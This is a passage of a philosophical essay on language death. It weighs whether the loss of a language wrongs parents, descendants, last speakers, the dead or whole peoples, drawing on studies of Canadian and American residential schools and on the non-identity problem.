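Patten's own proposal, in *Equal Recognition* (2014), is that the state should give its citizens' languages comparable support, roughly in proportion to how many people speak them, and accept the result. This avoids judging a policy by what later generations come to prefer. A small language could still die under such a policy. Its speakers could complain if the state had given it less than its share, but not simply because it had died. This standard of fairness is appealing, but proportional support may do little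 for a language with 500 speakers, since a school needs a teacher whether it has ten pupils or a thousand.

### How free the choice was

Berreby's *Dying tongues* quotes James Crawford, an American writer on language policy, as saying that "language death does not happen in privileged communities". If parents gave up languages only because they liked others better, we would expect rich and powerful groups to do it about as often as poor ones. The remark is a little too strong, since the wealthy Norman rulers of England eventually gave up French for the language of the people they ruled. But the usual pattern suggests that poverty and low status cause much of the loss.

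Mufwene agrees that the pressure is economic, though he thinks linguists put too much weight on lost pride and on schooling. In his view, Native Americans shifted to English mainly because they needed it for work and found it hard to keep up two languages in a largely monolingual country. The shift was sensible, but it was not free enough to remove all grounds for complaint, because Europeans had taken most of the land on which people once made a living without English. Mufwene also compares speakers who shift to poor people who leave their families to find work and would much prefer not to. A migrant's choice shows that leaving was his best option, but it would be odd to infer that he does not mind the separation.

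The Dahalo father may not have had much better options. His sons needed Swahili for school, and "Dahalo", the outsiders' name for his language, supposedly comes from a neighbouring people's word for "stupid" or "worthless". Its speakers call it *numma guhooni*. Not everyone there seems to have made the same choice, since Dahalo still had an estimated 580 native speakers in 2019, though counts of such small languages are often rough.

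One way to test parents' choice to give up a language is to ask whether they would have made it if keeping the language had brought no disadvantages. Some would have. A mother who associates the language with a cruel father or an arranged marriage might want her children to be rid of it, and the case that no one is harmed is strongest there. Many more parents would probably have kept the language, and their decision shows only that the disadvantages of keeping it were too great. Humans Who Read Grammars makes the same point, that in an ideal world nobody would have to abandon a cultural identity for a higher standard of living.

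The appeal to parental choice fails where the state took children away. McWhorter wrote in The New Republic's *Dying Languages Should Be Saved* that the first cause of recent language loss was active extermination, as when schools forbade Native Americans to speak their own languages, and that globalization came later. His description of language death as people coming together fits a couple who meet in Dar es Salaam much better than it fits the Carlisle school. Davis calls violent suppression the clearest case for helping those who resist it. Other claims in the argument may still hold after a forced shift, because the pupils' grandchildren have a complete language and may have good jobs. So someone could consistently think that the schools gravely wronged the pupils and their parents but left the grandchildren no worse off.

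### Whether the case depends on contentment

The claim that an outcome wrongs nobody if nobody complains is the weakest part of the argument. A woman whose relatives secretly cheat her out of an inheritance does not complain, but they have wronged her. And in surveys, many descendants do complain, at least among indigenous peoples in North America.

Grizelda Kristina, the last native speaker of Livonian, died in 2013. The language was once widely spoken on the coast of Latvia. According to The Spectator's *There is little sadder than the death of a language* (2025), a small group of revivalists regret growing up speaking Latvian and are learning Livonian from old textbooks. They regret it even though Latvian is a complete language and gave them a much larger community than Livonian could have. In 2022 a couple announced that they were raising their daughter to speak Livonian as her first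 language.

A defender can reply that people may regret a loss without having a justified complaint about it. Many adults wish their parents had made them keep up the piano, but few think their parents wronged them by letting them stop. The argument is therefore stronger if it claims only that descendants have no good grounds for complaint, whether or not they regret the loss. It can then cover the Livonian revivalists, and it doesn't have to assume anything about what people like Bogon's grandchildren feel.

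This version, however, depends on the other claims. A defender must show that the parents had a reasonable choice and that the children were owed only a complete language and a fair start in life. The Dahalo father's sons may well have had both. The grandchild of a Carlisle pupil may be just as content, but her contentment cannot replace a choice that her family never had.

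## Whether descendants can be harmed by a loss they do not feel

A contented person can still be badly off. In his essay "Death" (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. The man never finds out, so he never suffers from it, but Nagel thinks he is still unfortunate. In Nagel's view, betrayal is already bad for a person before he discovers it, and that is why the discovery makes him unhappy.

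He also describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mental condition of a contented infant. A carer meets his few needs and he has no worries. Most of us would pity him, although he doesn't mind his condition. We don't pity a three-month-old, whose mind and pleasures are much the same. The man is unfortunate because of the life he could have had, and asking him how he feels today would not reveal that.

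Nagel's cases do not settle whether descendants who feel no loss are worse off, because they involve things that nearly everyone agrees are good to have, such as loyal friends and a working mind, whether or not the person without them notices. Anyone who says that a Swahili-speaking boy is deprived because he does not speak Dahalo has to name something good that he lacks.

A boy whose father died before he was born, and whose stepfather brought him up lovingly, may reasonably feel the loss of the father he never knew while having no complaint about his stepfather. Similarly, a replacement language gives a child what any language gives, including friends, stories and a way to earn a living. But he cannot use it to talk to a grandmother who never learned it, and he will understand her songs only if someone translates them.

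The deprivation is therefore probably largest for people born soon after a language shift, who, unlike people born a century later, may have grandparents they can hardly talk to.

Nagel's essay gives another reason to doubt that distant descendants are deprived. He writes that blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for people if all humans were naturally blind. He thinks death is different because it takes away goods that the living already know. People who have never heard their ancestors' language are like the mole in that they have never known what they lack. But a mole can't learn to see, whereas people have learned Barngarla and Wampanoag. Descendants are more like someone who grew up without music in a town that could have had a music teacher. That person may have missed a lot, though it is hard to say how much.

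### Former pupils of boarding schools

The comparative account of harm requires comparing a person's life with the life they would otherwise have had. Economists have come closest to doing this for the indigenous children whom Canada and the United States sent to boarding schools. Many of these children arrived speaking their ancestral language, so they were not yet descendants in the strict sense, but their lives are much better documented than those of most people who lost a language.

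Feir (2013), in *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy*, used a 1991 survey of people aged 20 to 65 in western Canada who were registered under the Indian Act and belonged to a band, the Canadian legal term for a First Nation community. Of the former pupils, 39 percent had jobs, compared with 49 percent of the others, and they were about twice as likely to take part in traditional activities. These differences don't by themselves show that the schools made children poorer or more traditional, because former pupils were almost ten years older on average and officials had tended to pick children from poor or traditional homes.

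Feir needed something that affected a child's chance of being sent away but had no other effect on the child's later life. She used differences in how strongly the Catholic Church resisted closing residential schools. The government began to turn against the schools in 1945, and Feir argues that the Church resisted less where many Catholics lived nearby, because it had other institutions there. So she combined the national fall in residential enrolment with the share of Catholics among the non-indigenous people around each community in 1941. Enrolment fell faster where that share was higher. This let her compare older and younger people from the same community, in places where the schools had lost pupils at different speeds. She then repeated the analysis using whether the nearest school was open when a person was of school age, and how far away it was.

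The table gives the results in percentage points. The first column does not adjust for how officials chose the children, and the other two columns estimate the effect on those who attended.

| Outcome in adulthood | Ignoring selection | Using Catholic share | Using school openings and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | +7.0 | +17.9 | +18.8 |
| Employed | −4.5 | +14.5 | +17.2 |
| Received government transfers | +0.1 | −21.0 | −15.3 |
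| Lived in an Aboriginal community | −2.1 | −25.3 | −11.3 |
| Took part in traditional activities | +0.8 | −12.9 | −9.2 |
| Spoke an Aboriginal language at home | −2.1 | −7.6 | −9.5 |

About 20 percent of former pupils spoke an Aboriginal language at home. Feir's lower estimate is that about 28 percent would have done so if they had not attended. Her estimates for schooling are more certain than those for culture, and the margin of error for traditional activities includes no effect.

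The method works only if the share of Catholics had no other effect on the change between older and younger people. For example, Feir notes that if employers in Catholic areas stopped discriminating against indigenous workers sooner than employers elsewhere, she might mistake that for an effect of the schools. She did check whether non-indigenous people living nearby also did better when a residential school was open, which would have suggested another local cause, and found that they did not.

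*The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (Gregg, 2018) compares reservations in the United States instead of individuals. Gregg matched enrolment records from 1911 to 1932 with recent census data. Reservations that had sent a larger share of their pupils to off-reservation boarding schools now have higher high school graduation rates, higher income per person and less poverty. More of their residents speak only English, and their families are smaller. The results held up when he predicted how many children a reservation had sent from its distance to the nearest off-reservation school that later closed. Because he compared places, his results do not show whether any particular pupil gained.

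### What to count, and compared with what

In these studies, whether the average pupil was better off for going depends on how much weight one gives to gains in jobs and schooling and to losses of language and tradition. The comparative account provides no way to weigh an 18-point rise in graduation against an 8-point fall in speaking a language at home. Asking the pupils would not settle the question, because each might well have preferred whichever life he or she had grown up in.

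The studies also leave out many of the costs. Gregg, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (2017), warns that nobody should read his results as an endorsement of coercive assimilation, because costs he could not observe among the first pupils might outweigh the later gains. McBride (2020), in *A Lethal Education*, describes how off-reservation boarding schools in the United States spread infections that killed many pupils, whom no survey of living adults can include. Feir's survey also missed people in prison and homeless people. If residential schools made either outcome more likely, her estimates are too favourable to the schools.

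The evidence on health is mixed. Feir and Auld (2019), in *Indian Residential Schools, Height, and Body Mass Post-1930*, found that attending a Canadian school made people taller as adults, on average, and more likely to have a healthy weight. An American analysis reposted by Giving Compass links harsh features of boarding school, such as starting at seven or younger and rarely seeing family, to worse physical health in adulthood. Both could be right, because a school might have fed children better than a poor household could and still have harmed the ones it treated worst.

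To identify the worst schools, Feir divided the number of approved abuse claims by the number of pupils for each school and decade. Former pupils in the top 1 percent by this measure were 48 percentage points less likely to have a job than other former pupils, which cancelled the economic gains. This figure is very rough because only about 70 people in the sample were in this group. *The long-term effects of forcible assimilation policy* (2016), the published version of her study, also treats highly abusive schools as a possible exception to the average result. Someone asking whether a school harmed him needs to know about that school, even if a government deciding policy might care mostly about the average.

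The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of outcome. Some people under 49 in Feir's survey had lived away from home without attending a residential school, mostly, she thinks, in foster or boarding homes among non-indigenous people. Compared with this group, former residential pupils were about 20 percentage points less likely to have finished high school and 13 points less likely to have a job, but 18 points more likely to speak an Aboriginal language at home. Feir concludes that the schools assimilated children mainly by taking them from their homes, and that living among other indigenous children may even have helped them keep their culture.

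So a girl who would otherwise have stayed with her parents probably lost some of her language by attending, while a girl whom officials would otherwise have sent to a white foster family may have kept more of hers than she would have there. Taken literally, this means that a government can make a school harmless by planning to do something worse, which can't be right. The natural correction is to compare the girl's life with the one she was entitled to, perhaps at a good school near home that taught in both languages. Neither study could measure that life, because hardly any of these children were offered it. The correction also changes the account, because whether she was harmed now depends on what she was owed.

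Even on the literal version, people can be harmed when there is a gain on average. When Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, apologised in 2008, he said that the policy of assimilation was wrong and "has caused great harm" (Indigenous Foundations, *The Residential School System*, 2009). Suppose a careless driver breaks a woman's leg and she meets her future husband in the hospital. The driver harmed her, even if her life went better overall because of the accident. Similarly, a school could harm a boy by beating him for speaking Cree, even if he later found work because he could read English.

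Outcomes for the pupils' children were mixed. Feir (2015), in *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education*, studied indigenous children aged 7 to 15 in 2001 whose birth mothers had answered the survey. To account for differences between families, she used data on whether the mothers' siblings had gone to residential school. Children of former pupils were healthier on several measures and 5 percentage points less likely to have had a serious injury in the past year. But they were 12.5 percentage points less likely to enjoy school almost all the time, and 5 percentage points more likely to have been suspended or expelled. Feir suggests this was because their mothers had learned to distrust Western schooling.

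The comparative account makes it hard to claim that residential schools harmed these children's education, because a mother who had not been sent away would almost certainly have had different children.

### A family and its great-grandchild

Imagine a family in the valley where a hundred families speak a small language. In 1950, when their daughter Ruth is two, the parents switch to speaking only the national language with her. Ruth grows up, takes an office job in the city and marries a man she meets there. Their son Daniel is born in 1975, and his daughter Clara in 2005. Clara speaks the national language and has never heard the other one.

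Ruth already existed in 1950, so it makes sense to compare her actual life with the one she would have had if her parents had kept speaking the old language to her. She would probably have been bilingual and could have talked to her grandmother more easily. If her grandmother mattered to her and the city job would have been open to her anyway, Ruth was probably worse off for the change. If her parents were right that two languages would have held her back at school, she may not have been worse off.

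Clara has no such second life to compare with her own. If Ruth had grown up with the old language, she might have stayed in the valley, or gone to the city a year later and met somebody else. Even if she had married the same man, small changes in their lives would probably have led them to conceive at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm. Most philosophers think that the resulting child would have been a different person. Without the shift, then, neither Daniel nor Clara would have existed. If Clara's life is worth living, the shift can't have left her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

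Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Derek Parfit named it and discussed it at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a talk on climate ethics, the philosopher Kahane introduces it with the case of a couple who could conceive a child during a rubella epidemic or wait a few months until it passes. If they don't wait, their child will be born deaf and blind. Most people think it would be wrong not to wait. But if the couple had waited, they would have had a different child, and the deaf and blind child would never have existed. If an act is wrong only when it harms someone, and the couple harmed nobody, they did nothing wrong. Kahane says philosophers still have no agreed solution after about 40 years.

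If the non-identity problem defeats the complaint that language shift harmed Clara, it also defeats the reply that she should be grateful for the shift. Kahane points out that people in rich countries can't easily say that the Industrial Revolution benefited them, since they would not exist without it. Someone who defends language shift by pointing to Clara's good job and wide circle of friends faces the same difficulty. The shift did not make her better off, because without it she would not exist.

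Policies quickly change who is born, and Kahane finds it odd that hardly anyone has asked how quickly. In a valley that changes its language, the effect probably begins with the next baby. If Ruth has a younger brother, conceived after their parents changed their habits at home, he too might owe his existence to the change. The children aged 7 to 15 whom Feir studied were born decades after officials began compelling school attendance, to mothers whose lives the schools had shaped. So on the comparative account, hardly anyone alive today can complain about decisions made before 1950.

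The non-identity problem rules out complaints about the events that led to Daniel's birth, but not about how others treated him afterwards. He could have learned the language from Ruth's parents in 1980, if they were alive and willing. If they refused, or if a school told the family that a second language would confuse him, then he lost something he could otherwise have had.

### Replies and what they cost

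Some philosophers identify harm without comparing a person's life to what it would otherwise have been. Lukas Meyer has argued that an act can harm people by causing their lives to fall below a threshold of decency, even if they would otherwise not have existed. This view gives the right answer in many hard cases. If officials drive a people into poverty and that people's grandchildren grow up hungry, the officials harm the grandchildren, although those particular children would not have been born without the policy.

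The threshold gives little help with unfelt loss, because Clara is well above it. She has a complete language, an education and friends. If we raised the threshold and said that nobody has a decent life without an ancestral language, nearly everyone alive would fall below it, since most of us have ancestors who gave up a language. Descendants who fall below a sensible threshold usually do so because of poverty or bad health. A poor man whose ancestors always spoke English would have the same complaint as a poor man whose ancestors spoke Ojibwe, so the complaint would not depend on the lost language.

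George Sher's "Transgenerational Compensation" (2005) replies by keeping the comparison but applying it to a later wrong. Suppose Ruth lost the language because officials took her to a boarding school, not because her parents chose to drop it. The government then owed Ruth compensation, such as money or language classes for her and her children, but it still had not provided any when Daniel was born in 1975. If it had compensated her in 1976, Daniel, who was already alive, might have learned the language from his mother's lessons or grown up less poor. The failure to compensate her that year left him worse off than he would otherwise have been. When Clara is born, the government still owes Daniel for that failure, and by not compensating him it harms her.

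Andrew I. Cohen tried to complete this argument in 2009 by explaining why a debt to a parent should give the child a complaint. Parents owe their children support. Someone who wrongly withholds what he owes the parents makes it harder for them to give that support, and so wrongs the children too. The government can't answer Daniel's complaint by saying he would not exist without the boarding school, because his complaint is about the debt, not the school.

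This seems to me the best of the replies, but it covers only cases where somebody had a duty to repair an original wrong. If Ruth's parents simply preferred the national language, as the Dahalo father did, nobody owed her anything. The claim may also weaken over time. Suppose that a family with proper help would have had a one-in-three chance of passing the language on to each generation. Helping Ruth would then have given Daniel a one-in-three chance of speaking it, and Clara about one in nine. Poverty could last longer than this, and so could a claim based on it. And once the last fluent speakers have died, the government can no longer give Clara what it could have given Daniel. It can offer her a reconstructed language from a textbook, which has some value but is not the same.

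The argument does draw attention to what a government can still do for children who already exist. In Feir's study of the second generation, the bad effects on schooling appeared only among children whose teachers had not taught them an Aboriginal language. Schools that teach such a language may also differ in other ways, such as being on a reserve. But if the teaching itself made the difference, withholding it harmed those children in the ordinary comparative sense, whatever led to their birth.

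The legal philosopher Ori Herstein argues that a person can be harmed through belonging to a harmed group. A people can last for centuries while its members change, so the Crow, for example, can be worse off as a group than they would have been without an injustice, even though none of today's Crow would have been born without it. Herstein adds that members' wellbeing depends partly on how their group is doing, so an injustice that harmed the group also harmed the people who now belong to it. The section *Harm to last speakers, ancestors and the group, and loss without a victim* covers whether a group can be harmed in its own right.

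A critic can object that Herstein infers harm to Clara from harm to the group without showing that she is worse off than she would have been, which was the original difficulty. Herstein can answer that it is bad for people when a group central to their lives is in a poor state, much as it is bad for a child to be born into an unhappy family. But this answer applies only to people whose lives do center on the group. It fits the respondents to the Historical Loss Scale, who identify with their peoples and often think about what they lost. It does not fit Clara, who thinks of herself as a city girl with some relatives in a valley, or Bogon's grandchildren if they regard themselves simply as speakers of Mvop. So Herstein's account works better for people who already feel the loss than for those who don't.

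The remaining option is to deny that an act must harm somebody to be wrong. On total utilitarianism, as Kahane describes it, all that matters is which outcome contains more good, whoever enjoys it. That avoids the non-identity problem but has other problems, such as an apparent duty to have as many children as possible, provided their lives are worth living. Parfit provisionally suggested choosing the better outcome only between outcomes with the same number of people. Kahane objects that large policies nearly always change the number as well. This seems true of boarding schools, since Gregg found smaller families on the reservations that had sent more children to them. Kahane leans towards a mixed view, in which harm to people who exist, or will exist anyway, counts for more but impersonal value also counts. Clara's case would then depend on whether the death of a language is bad even if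 it harms nobody, which is a separate dispute.

### Whether the wrong lapses with time

Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, has argued that a duty to correct an injustice can end even if nobody ever fulfilled it. As Song summarises the argument, circumstances can change after an injustice in ways that matter morally, so that correcting it is no longer justified.

In one of Waldron's examples, several groups on a savanna each have their own waterhole, and one group seizes another's. Then a drought dries up most of the holes, and justice requires everyone to share the few that are left. The thieves are now entitled to drink from the hole they stole, because they would be entitled to share it even if they had never stolen it. Without excusing the theft, Waldron concludes that returning the hole to its first owners for their use alone would now be unjust.

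Waldron was thinking mainly of land taken from indigenous peoples, where millions of other people now live. Learning a language does not take it away from anyone else, so a state can pay for lessons in the old language of Ruth's valley. But if the valley has lived in the national language since the 1950s, a government that tried to restore the old one by making schools teach only in it would be treating Clara's children much as an earlier government might have treated Ruth. Changed circumstances could therefore end the case for compulsory restoration without ending the case for offering lessons.

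Song asks when a state that has failed a minority language may stop trying to revive it. She imagines a minority, the Endangers, who are shifting to the language of a dominant group, the Safe, partly because of unjust social pressures. In her first case, the Endangers assimilate completely. They speak the dominant language, share the Safe's attitudes towards both languages, and no longer have a complaint about their dignity. The duty to revive their old language would then lapse fully, and the state could fund languages according to how many people speak them, or even support only the dominant one.

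Song thinks this case is much too idealized. In her second, more realistic case, most Endangers are only partly assimilated. Some speak the dominant language badly, and many value it because it helps them get on in life but still feel that the old one is theirs. The duty then lapses only in part. For example, if justice originally required the state to divide its language funds equally between the two groups, it might now require a split of six to four or seven to three.

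She offers three tests for whether the duty has lapsed, all concerned with dignity and sensitive to history. One is whether people who have changed language are accepted as real speakers of the new one. She takes this from Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and critic of colonialism, who described how the French treated Martinicans who spoke perfect French as if they were only imitating it. If that happens to the people who have assimilated best, others can reasonably expect the same and have good reason to want their own language supported.

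Another test, from the political philosopher Anna Stilz, is whether speaking the dominant language means bowing down to a more powerful group. Song adds that the complaint is stronger when the inequality has a long history. If the Safe look down on both the Endangers and some recent immigrants, the Endangers have the stronger claim because the Safe have dominated them for generations. British people once looked down on American English, but Song thinks whatever injustice there was has lapsed because the United States became a superpower.

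Song's last test is whether the state has given the minority good reason to believe that it will now treat them fairly. She adapts this from Timothy Waligore, who argues that African Americans can reasonably distrust a government with a long record of injustice even after its policies improve. Promises are easy to make, so a government may have to do something expensive to be believed. For a language, that could mean paying for schools and public services in it even when the number of speakers alone would not justify them.

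Song's approach is based on how people are treated now and what they can reasonably resent, and it uses the past only to interpret the present. It therefore does not require comparing Clara with a Clara who never existed, and it is a better guide than the comparative account to what a government should do about living people. But it also means that a state can owe less after a more thorough injustice. If a state destroys a language so completely that the descendants forget they ever had one, nobody has a dignity-based complaint left, and the duty to revive the language lapses.

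Song notes that a duty to revive a language may lapse only temporarily and could return if circumstances change again. That matters for people like the Sami on Norway's northern coast who learned only as adults that they were Sami. Under Song's tests, Norway might have owed them very little before they knew. That seems too generous to Norway, since its own policy was a large part of why they had not been told. A better test would give weight to the absence of complaints only among people who know what happened to their families.

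## Harm to last speakers, ancestors and the group, and loss without a victim

After his brother Juan died of malaria in 1999, Amadeo García García had nobody left to talk to in Taushiro, a language of the Peruvian Amazon with no known relatives. His children live in Puerto Rico, where he cannot teach them the language. By the end of 2017, he and linguists from Peru's Ministry of Culture had built a database of 1,500 words, 27 stories and three songs.

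García lost something in 1999 whether or not his children ever miss Taushiro. So people who doubt that the loss harms descendants like Clara can still think it harms the last speakers, the ancestors or the group as a whole. Or they can think it is bad even if it harms no one.

### What last speakers can no longer do

Nowak (2019), in *Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing*, argues that people in García's position lose the ability to do certain things with words. He first sets aside two more familiar complaints, that linguists lose data when a language dies and that injustice often causes the loss. He thinks something significant would disappear even if we knew in advance that the language had nothing to teach linguists. He also thinks there would still be much to lament if a minority had full equality, kept its culture and lost only its language.

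Nowak's argument is about speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, refusing or insulting. Philosophers usually classify these broadly, so a promise in Taushiro and a promise in Spanish count as the same kind of act. Nowak wants a finer classification, and he begins with slurs. "Boche" and "German" refer to the same people, but someone who says "Boche" disparages them. He favours the view that the two words have the same meaning and differ only in their history. On this view, "Boche" is offensive because people who despised Germans used it. Competent speakers know roughly that history, and using a slur with a different history counts as a different kind of insult.

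Nowak thinks the point holds for all speech. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Tatiana begins her love letter to Onegin with the formal Russian word for "you", switches to the familiar form at line 34, and returns to the formal one only when she closes. The sudden intimacy is obvious to a Russian reader. Standard modern English has only one "you", so the translators Vladimir Nabokov and James Falen each used "thine" once and then stopped marking the difference. French has two forms, and Nabokov's French version of the letter keeps the change. An English translator can add a note, but Nowak compares this to explaining a joke, which tells people why they should have laughed without making them laugh. He finds the same dependence on particular words in ordinary life, such as in a London advertisement for a chicken sandwich that works only because "fillet" sounds like "fill it".

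A joke also needs somebody who can understand it. In the 1990s the philosophers Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby argued that some speech acts fail if hearers do not recognise them. In their view, if pornography has led a man not to hear a woman's "no" as a refusal, she has spoken but has not managed to refuse. They called this silencing. Philosophers dispute whether every speech act needs such recognition, since a lie is still a lie if nobody spots it. Nowak relies only on the weaker claim that recognition must be possible for the acts he has in mind. The last speakers of a language can still pronounce its words, but eventually nobody can recognise what they are doing with them. Recordings don't solve this, because a recorded story also needs hearers who can understand it.

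Some silencing is harmless, as when a child can't arrest people by announcing that they are under arrest. Nowak gives two reasons why the silencing of last speakers is different. First, people show who they are partly through how they speak, so they have a fundamental interest in belonging to a community that fully understands their words. Second, last speakers' silencing is permanent, results from their membership in a group they did not choose to join, and usually has unjust causes.

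Nowak takes his second reason from a contrast drawn by the philosopher Ishani Maitra. In one case, a dinner guest says he has had enough, but his hostess takes this for politeness and keeps serving him. In the other, a black student offers a good objection in a philosophy class, but the teacher, who expects little of black students, explains the lesson to him again. She then recognises the same objection when a white student makes it. The guest's problem ends with dinner, but the student will face the same problem elsewhere, and Nowak thinks last speakers are in a similar position to the student.

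Nowak accepts the objection that all languages change, so old people everywhere lose speech acts that the young no longer recognise, but thinks their loss is much smaller than García's. A speaker of Multicultural London English, a dialect that developed in the city's mixed neighbourhoods, may find that an upper-class dinner companion misses much of what she means. But they share most of their language, each could learn the other's habits, and, unlike García, she can go home to people who understand her fully.

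This argument doesn't depend on the idea, which McWhorter attacks, that each language carries its own view of the world. Nowak himself rejects that idea in *Multiculturalism, Autonomy, and Language Preservation*. He notes that someone who reads *Crime and Punishment* in translation can follow the whole story and misses only the way it is told. He also doubts that anyone could show that a people makes a value judgment because it has a word for it, rather than the other way around.

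### Objections to the argument about silencing

Søgaard (2024), in *What is lost when a language dies?*, replies that Nowak gives no evidence for two premises. The first is that people need cultural knowledge to give their acts illocutionary force, such as the force of a promise or a refusal, and the second is that they need language to do so. The second premise looks false, since people refuse food by shaking their heads. Søgaard concludes that when a language dies, its speakers keep their illocutionary force.

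He is right about the broad classification, and Nowak agrees. A last speaker who knows another language can still make promises and give permission in it. But the dispute is about finer acts, and examples of gestures can't settle it, because a shake of the head can't do what Tatiana does when she slips from one "you" to the other. Søgaard's objection is stronger against the comparison with other kinds of silencing. García can refuse anything in Spanish, so he is much better off than a woman whose refusal of sex a man does not recognise. Nowak says readers can accept his argument without deciding how these two interests compare.

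Nowak's argument is strongest for people who learned the replacement language late. It is weaker for the bilingual generation that most language shifts pass through, because Nowak bases the harm on an interest in having at least one community where one can speak with a native voice. García's Spanish may not give him that. Bogon, who lived to a great age among speakers of Mvop, may well have spoken it like a native, in which case he had such a community until he died. Either way, he lost whatever he could do only in Kasabe.

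The argument also seems to lead to an odd recommendation. If the harm falls on people who grow up with a language and then lose everyone who understands it, one way to reduce the harm is to have fewer people in that position. In a footnote crediting the philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé and the journal's editors, Nowak concedes that someone who counted only these harms might want to help communities move to dominant languages more quickly. In the valley of a hundred families, parents in the last ten households might spare a daughter this harm by not teaching her the old language, and a partly successful revival might only produce a few more isolated speakers. A fully successful revival would also prevent the harm, but it would take far more resources.

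Nowak does not want to speed up the transition. He thinks everyone loses something in a world with fewer expressive possibilities, but he left that idea for later work. This is a different kind of claim because it no longer depends on what happens to people like García.

### Isolation, alienation and extinction

Song argues that approaches based only on autonomy or only on dignity miss some of the harm that language loss can do. She lists six interests that people have in language: democracy, unity, opportunity, a shared "life-world", dignity, and the security of being able to go on speaking their own language. In her view, language loss is harmful when it is abrupt, meaning that people cannot enjoy these interests. She argues that linguistic isolation, linguistic alienation and language extinction may all be harmful in this way.

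García's position is obviously isolating, and Harrison (2007) describes in *When Languages Die* how speakers can be isolated even before only one is left. Vasya Gabov, at 54, was the youngest fluent speaker of Ös, a Siberian language with fewer than 30 speakers, and he rarely had a chance to use it. Only one couple still spoke Ös to each other every day at home, and by 2005 the husband had lost much of his hearing. Harrison writes that people in this position become almost invisible to neighbours who do not acknowledge their language.

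Alienation could affect someone who has plenty of people to talk to. A boarding school pupil might come home speaking too little Cree to talk easily with her parents, while white employers treated her English as an imitation of theirs. Many people around her would still speak Cree, so she would not be a last speaker, and Song's argument would fit her better than Nowak's. Extinction happens to a language as a whole, and a speaker who had few people to talk to in it then permanently has none.

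These harms do not depend entirely on regret either. Harrison found that some last speakers were sad or angry, others were resigned, and some thought of the change as progress. Nowak also notes that not all speakers of vanishing languages lament them. An untroubled last speaker has lost the same abilities as an unhappy one, but how much those abilities matter surely depends on what the person wants to do with them. Nowak makes the loss vivid by imagining Pushkin as one of the last speakers of Russian. A man who never cared for stories and was glad to leave his village would lose less than Pushkin.

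None of this harm passes to descendants who are native speakers of the new language. García's children can do everything in their language that other native speakers can do, so the harm Nowak describes will end when García dies.

### What the dead wanted

In the poem "Exegi monumentum", Pushkin's speaker claims that he has built himself a monument in words that will outlast a famous monument to Alexander I, and that people across the Russian empire will speak of him. Nowak says that if Russian died out, Pushkin's intention that the poem endure would be frustrated. Pushkin died in 1837, so the harm, if there is one, would be to a dead man.

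Many philosophers, following Epicurus, have denied that anyone can harm the dead, because there is no longer anyone to harm. George Pitcher answered in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that the victim is the person who was once alive. Suppose the world had been destroyed during the presidency of Ronald Reagan's successor. It would then have been true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president, although nobody could have known it. The later event would make this true without causing anything in the past. Similarly, if Russian dies out in 2300, it was already true during Pushkin's life that his hope would fail.

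Pitcher's answer explains how a later event could harm someone, but not which disappointed hopes count as harms. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that seemed fatal and strongly wanting her to recover. She recovers long after he has forgotten her. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better, even though he got what he wanted. So a disappointed hope harms a person only if it was closely enough connected with that person's own life.

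Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) helps to explain what that connection might be. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks most of them would be deeply dismayed and would find many of their activities less worthwhile. A cancer researcher whose work might take a century would have little reason to continue. He thinks the effect would extend to art, scholarship and perhaps everyday pleasures, because much of the point of what people do now depends on their assumption that others will come after them and go on valuing things. He also thinks that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

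An elder who spends her evenings teaching children the songs for a ceremony relies on successors. If the children stop singing them as soon as she dies, her teaching has achieved less than she believed, even if she died happy. She is like the man in Nagel's example who never learns that his friends betray him, except that her project fails after her death. Because the harm consists in that failure, her grandchildren's contentment doesn't reduce it. For her, the worst outcome might be that her grandchildren forget so completely that they have nothing to regret.

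Scheffler's example gives this account less support than it seems to, because his asteroid leaves nobody alive. After a language shift, the grandchildren still marry, quarrel, sing and raise families in the new language. The asteroid case may show that we need successors who find their lives worth living, but it doesn't show that they have to do so in our language. The elder has still lost something, because she wanted these songs, and not just singing, to last. But most of what gave her life its point can continue without them.

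Not everyone who spoke a dying language wanted it to continue. Ladefoged's Dahalo acquaintance was proud that his sons spoke Swahili, so if the wishes of the dead matter, his wishes count in favour of the shift to Swahili. Most speakers probably had no view about the future of their language, because it had never occurred to them that it might end. Scheffler could answer that people often depend on things they take for granted, as his asteroid example is meant to show. But it is hard to say what these speakers were depending on. A woman who assumed that her great-grandchildren would speak Kasabe might have found, if asked, that she cared only about having great-grandchildren.

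Even real harm to the dead must be weighed against the interests of the living. Some Crow warriors no doubt hoped that their grandsons would take scalps, but that hope placed no obligation on the grandsons. It seems reasonable to ask descendants to listen to what their ancestors hoped for, and perhaps to keep the recordings, but unreasonable to ask them to live in a particular language to fulfil those hopes. Last speakers often asked for less. The last Warrungu speaker wanted a written record, which Tsunoda could give him whether or not anyone in his family ever learned the language.

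### A people as the victim

Herstein's argument, discussed in the previous section, uses harm to a group to explain how its present members are harmed. A bolder view is that a people can be harmed in its own right, even if none of its living members is. This would avoid the non-identity problem, because the Crow people existed before they moved to the reservation and still exist now, although with entirely different members. So it makes sense to ask how the Crow would be doing today if the United States had treated them justly.

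People often talk about harm to groups, saying that a bankruptcy was bad for a firm or that relegation was bad for a football club. International law also treats groups as victims. The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948 protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups "as such", and one of the acts it forbids is taking children from a group by force. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide", wanted the law to cover the destruction of a group's culture as well. An early draft did, and it listed banning a group's language among the forbidden acts, but delegates removed that part before the vote. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission nevertheless concluded in 2015 that the residential schools had been part of a policy of cultural genocide.

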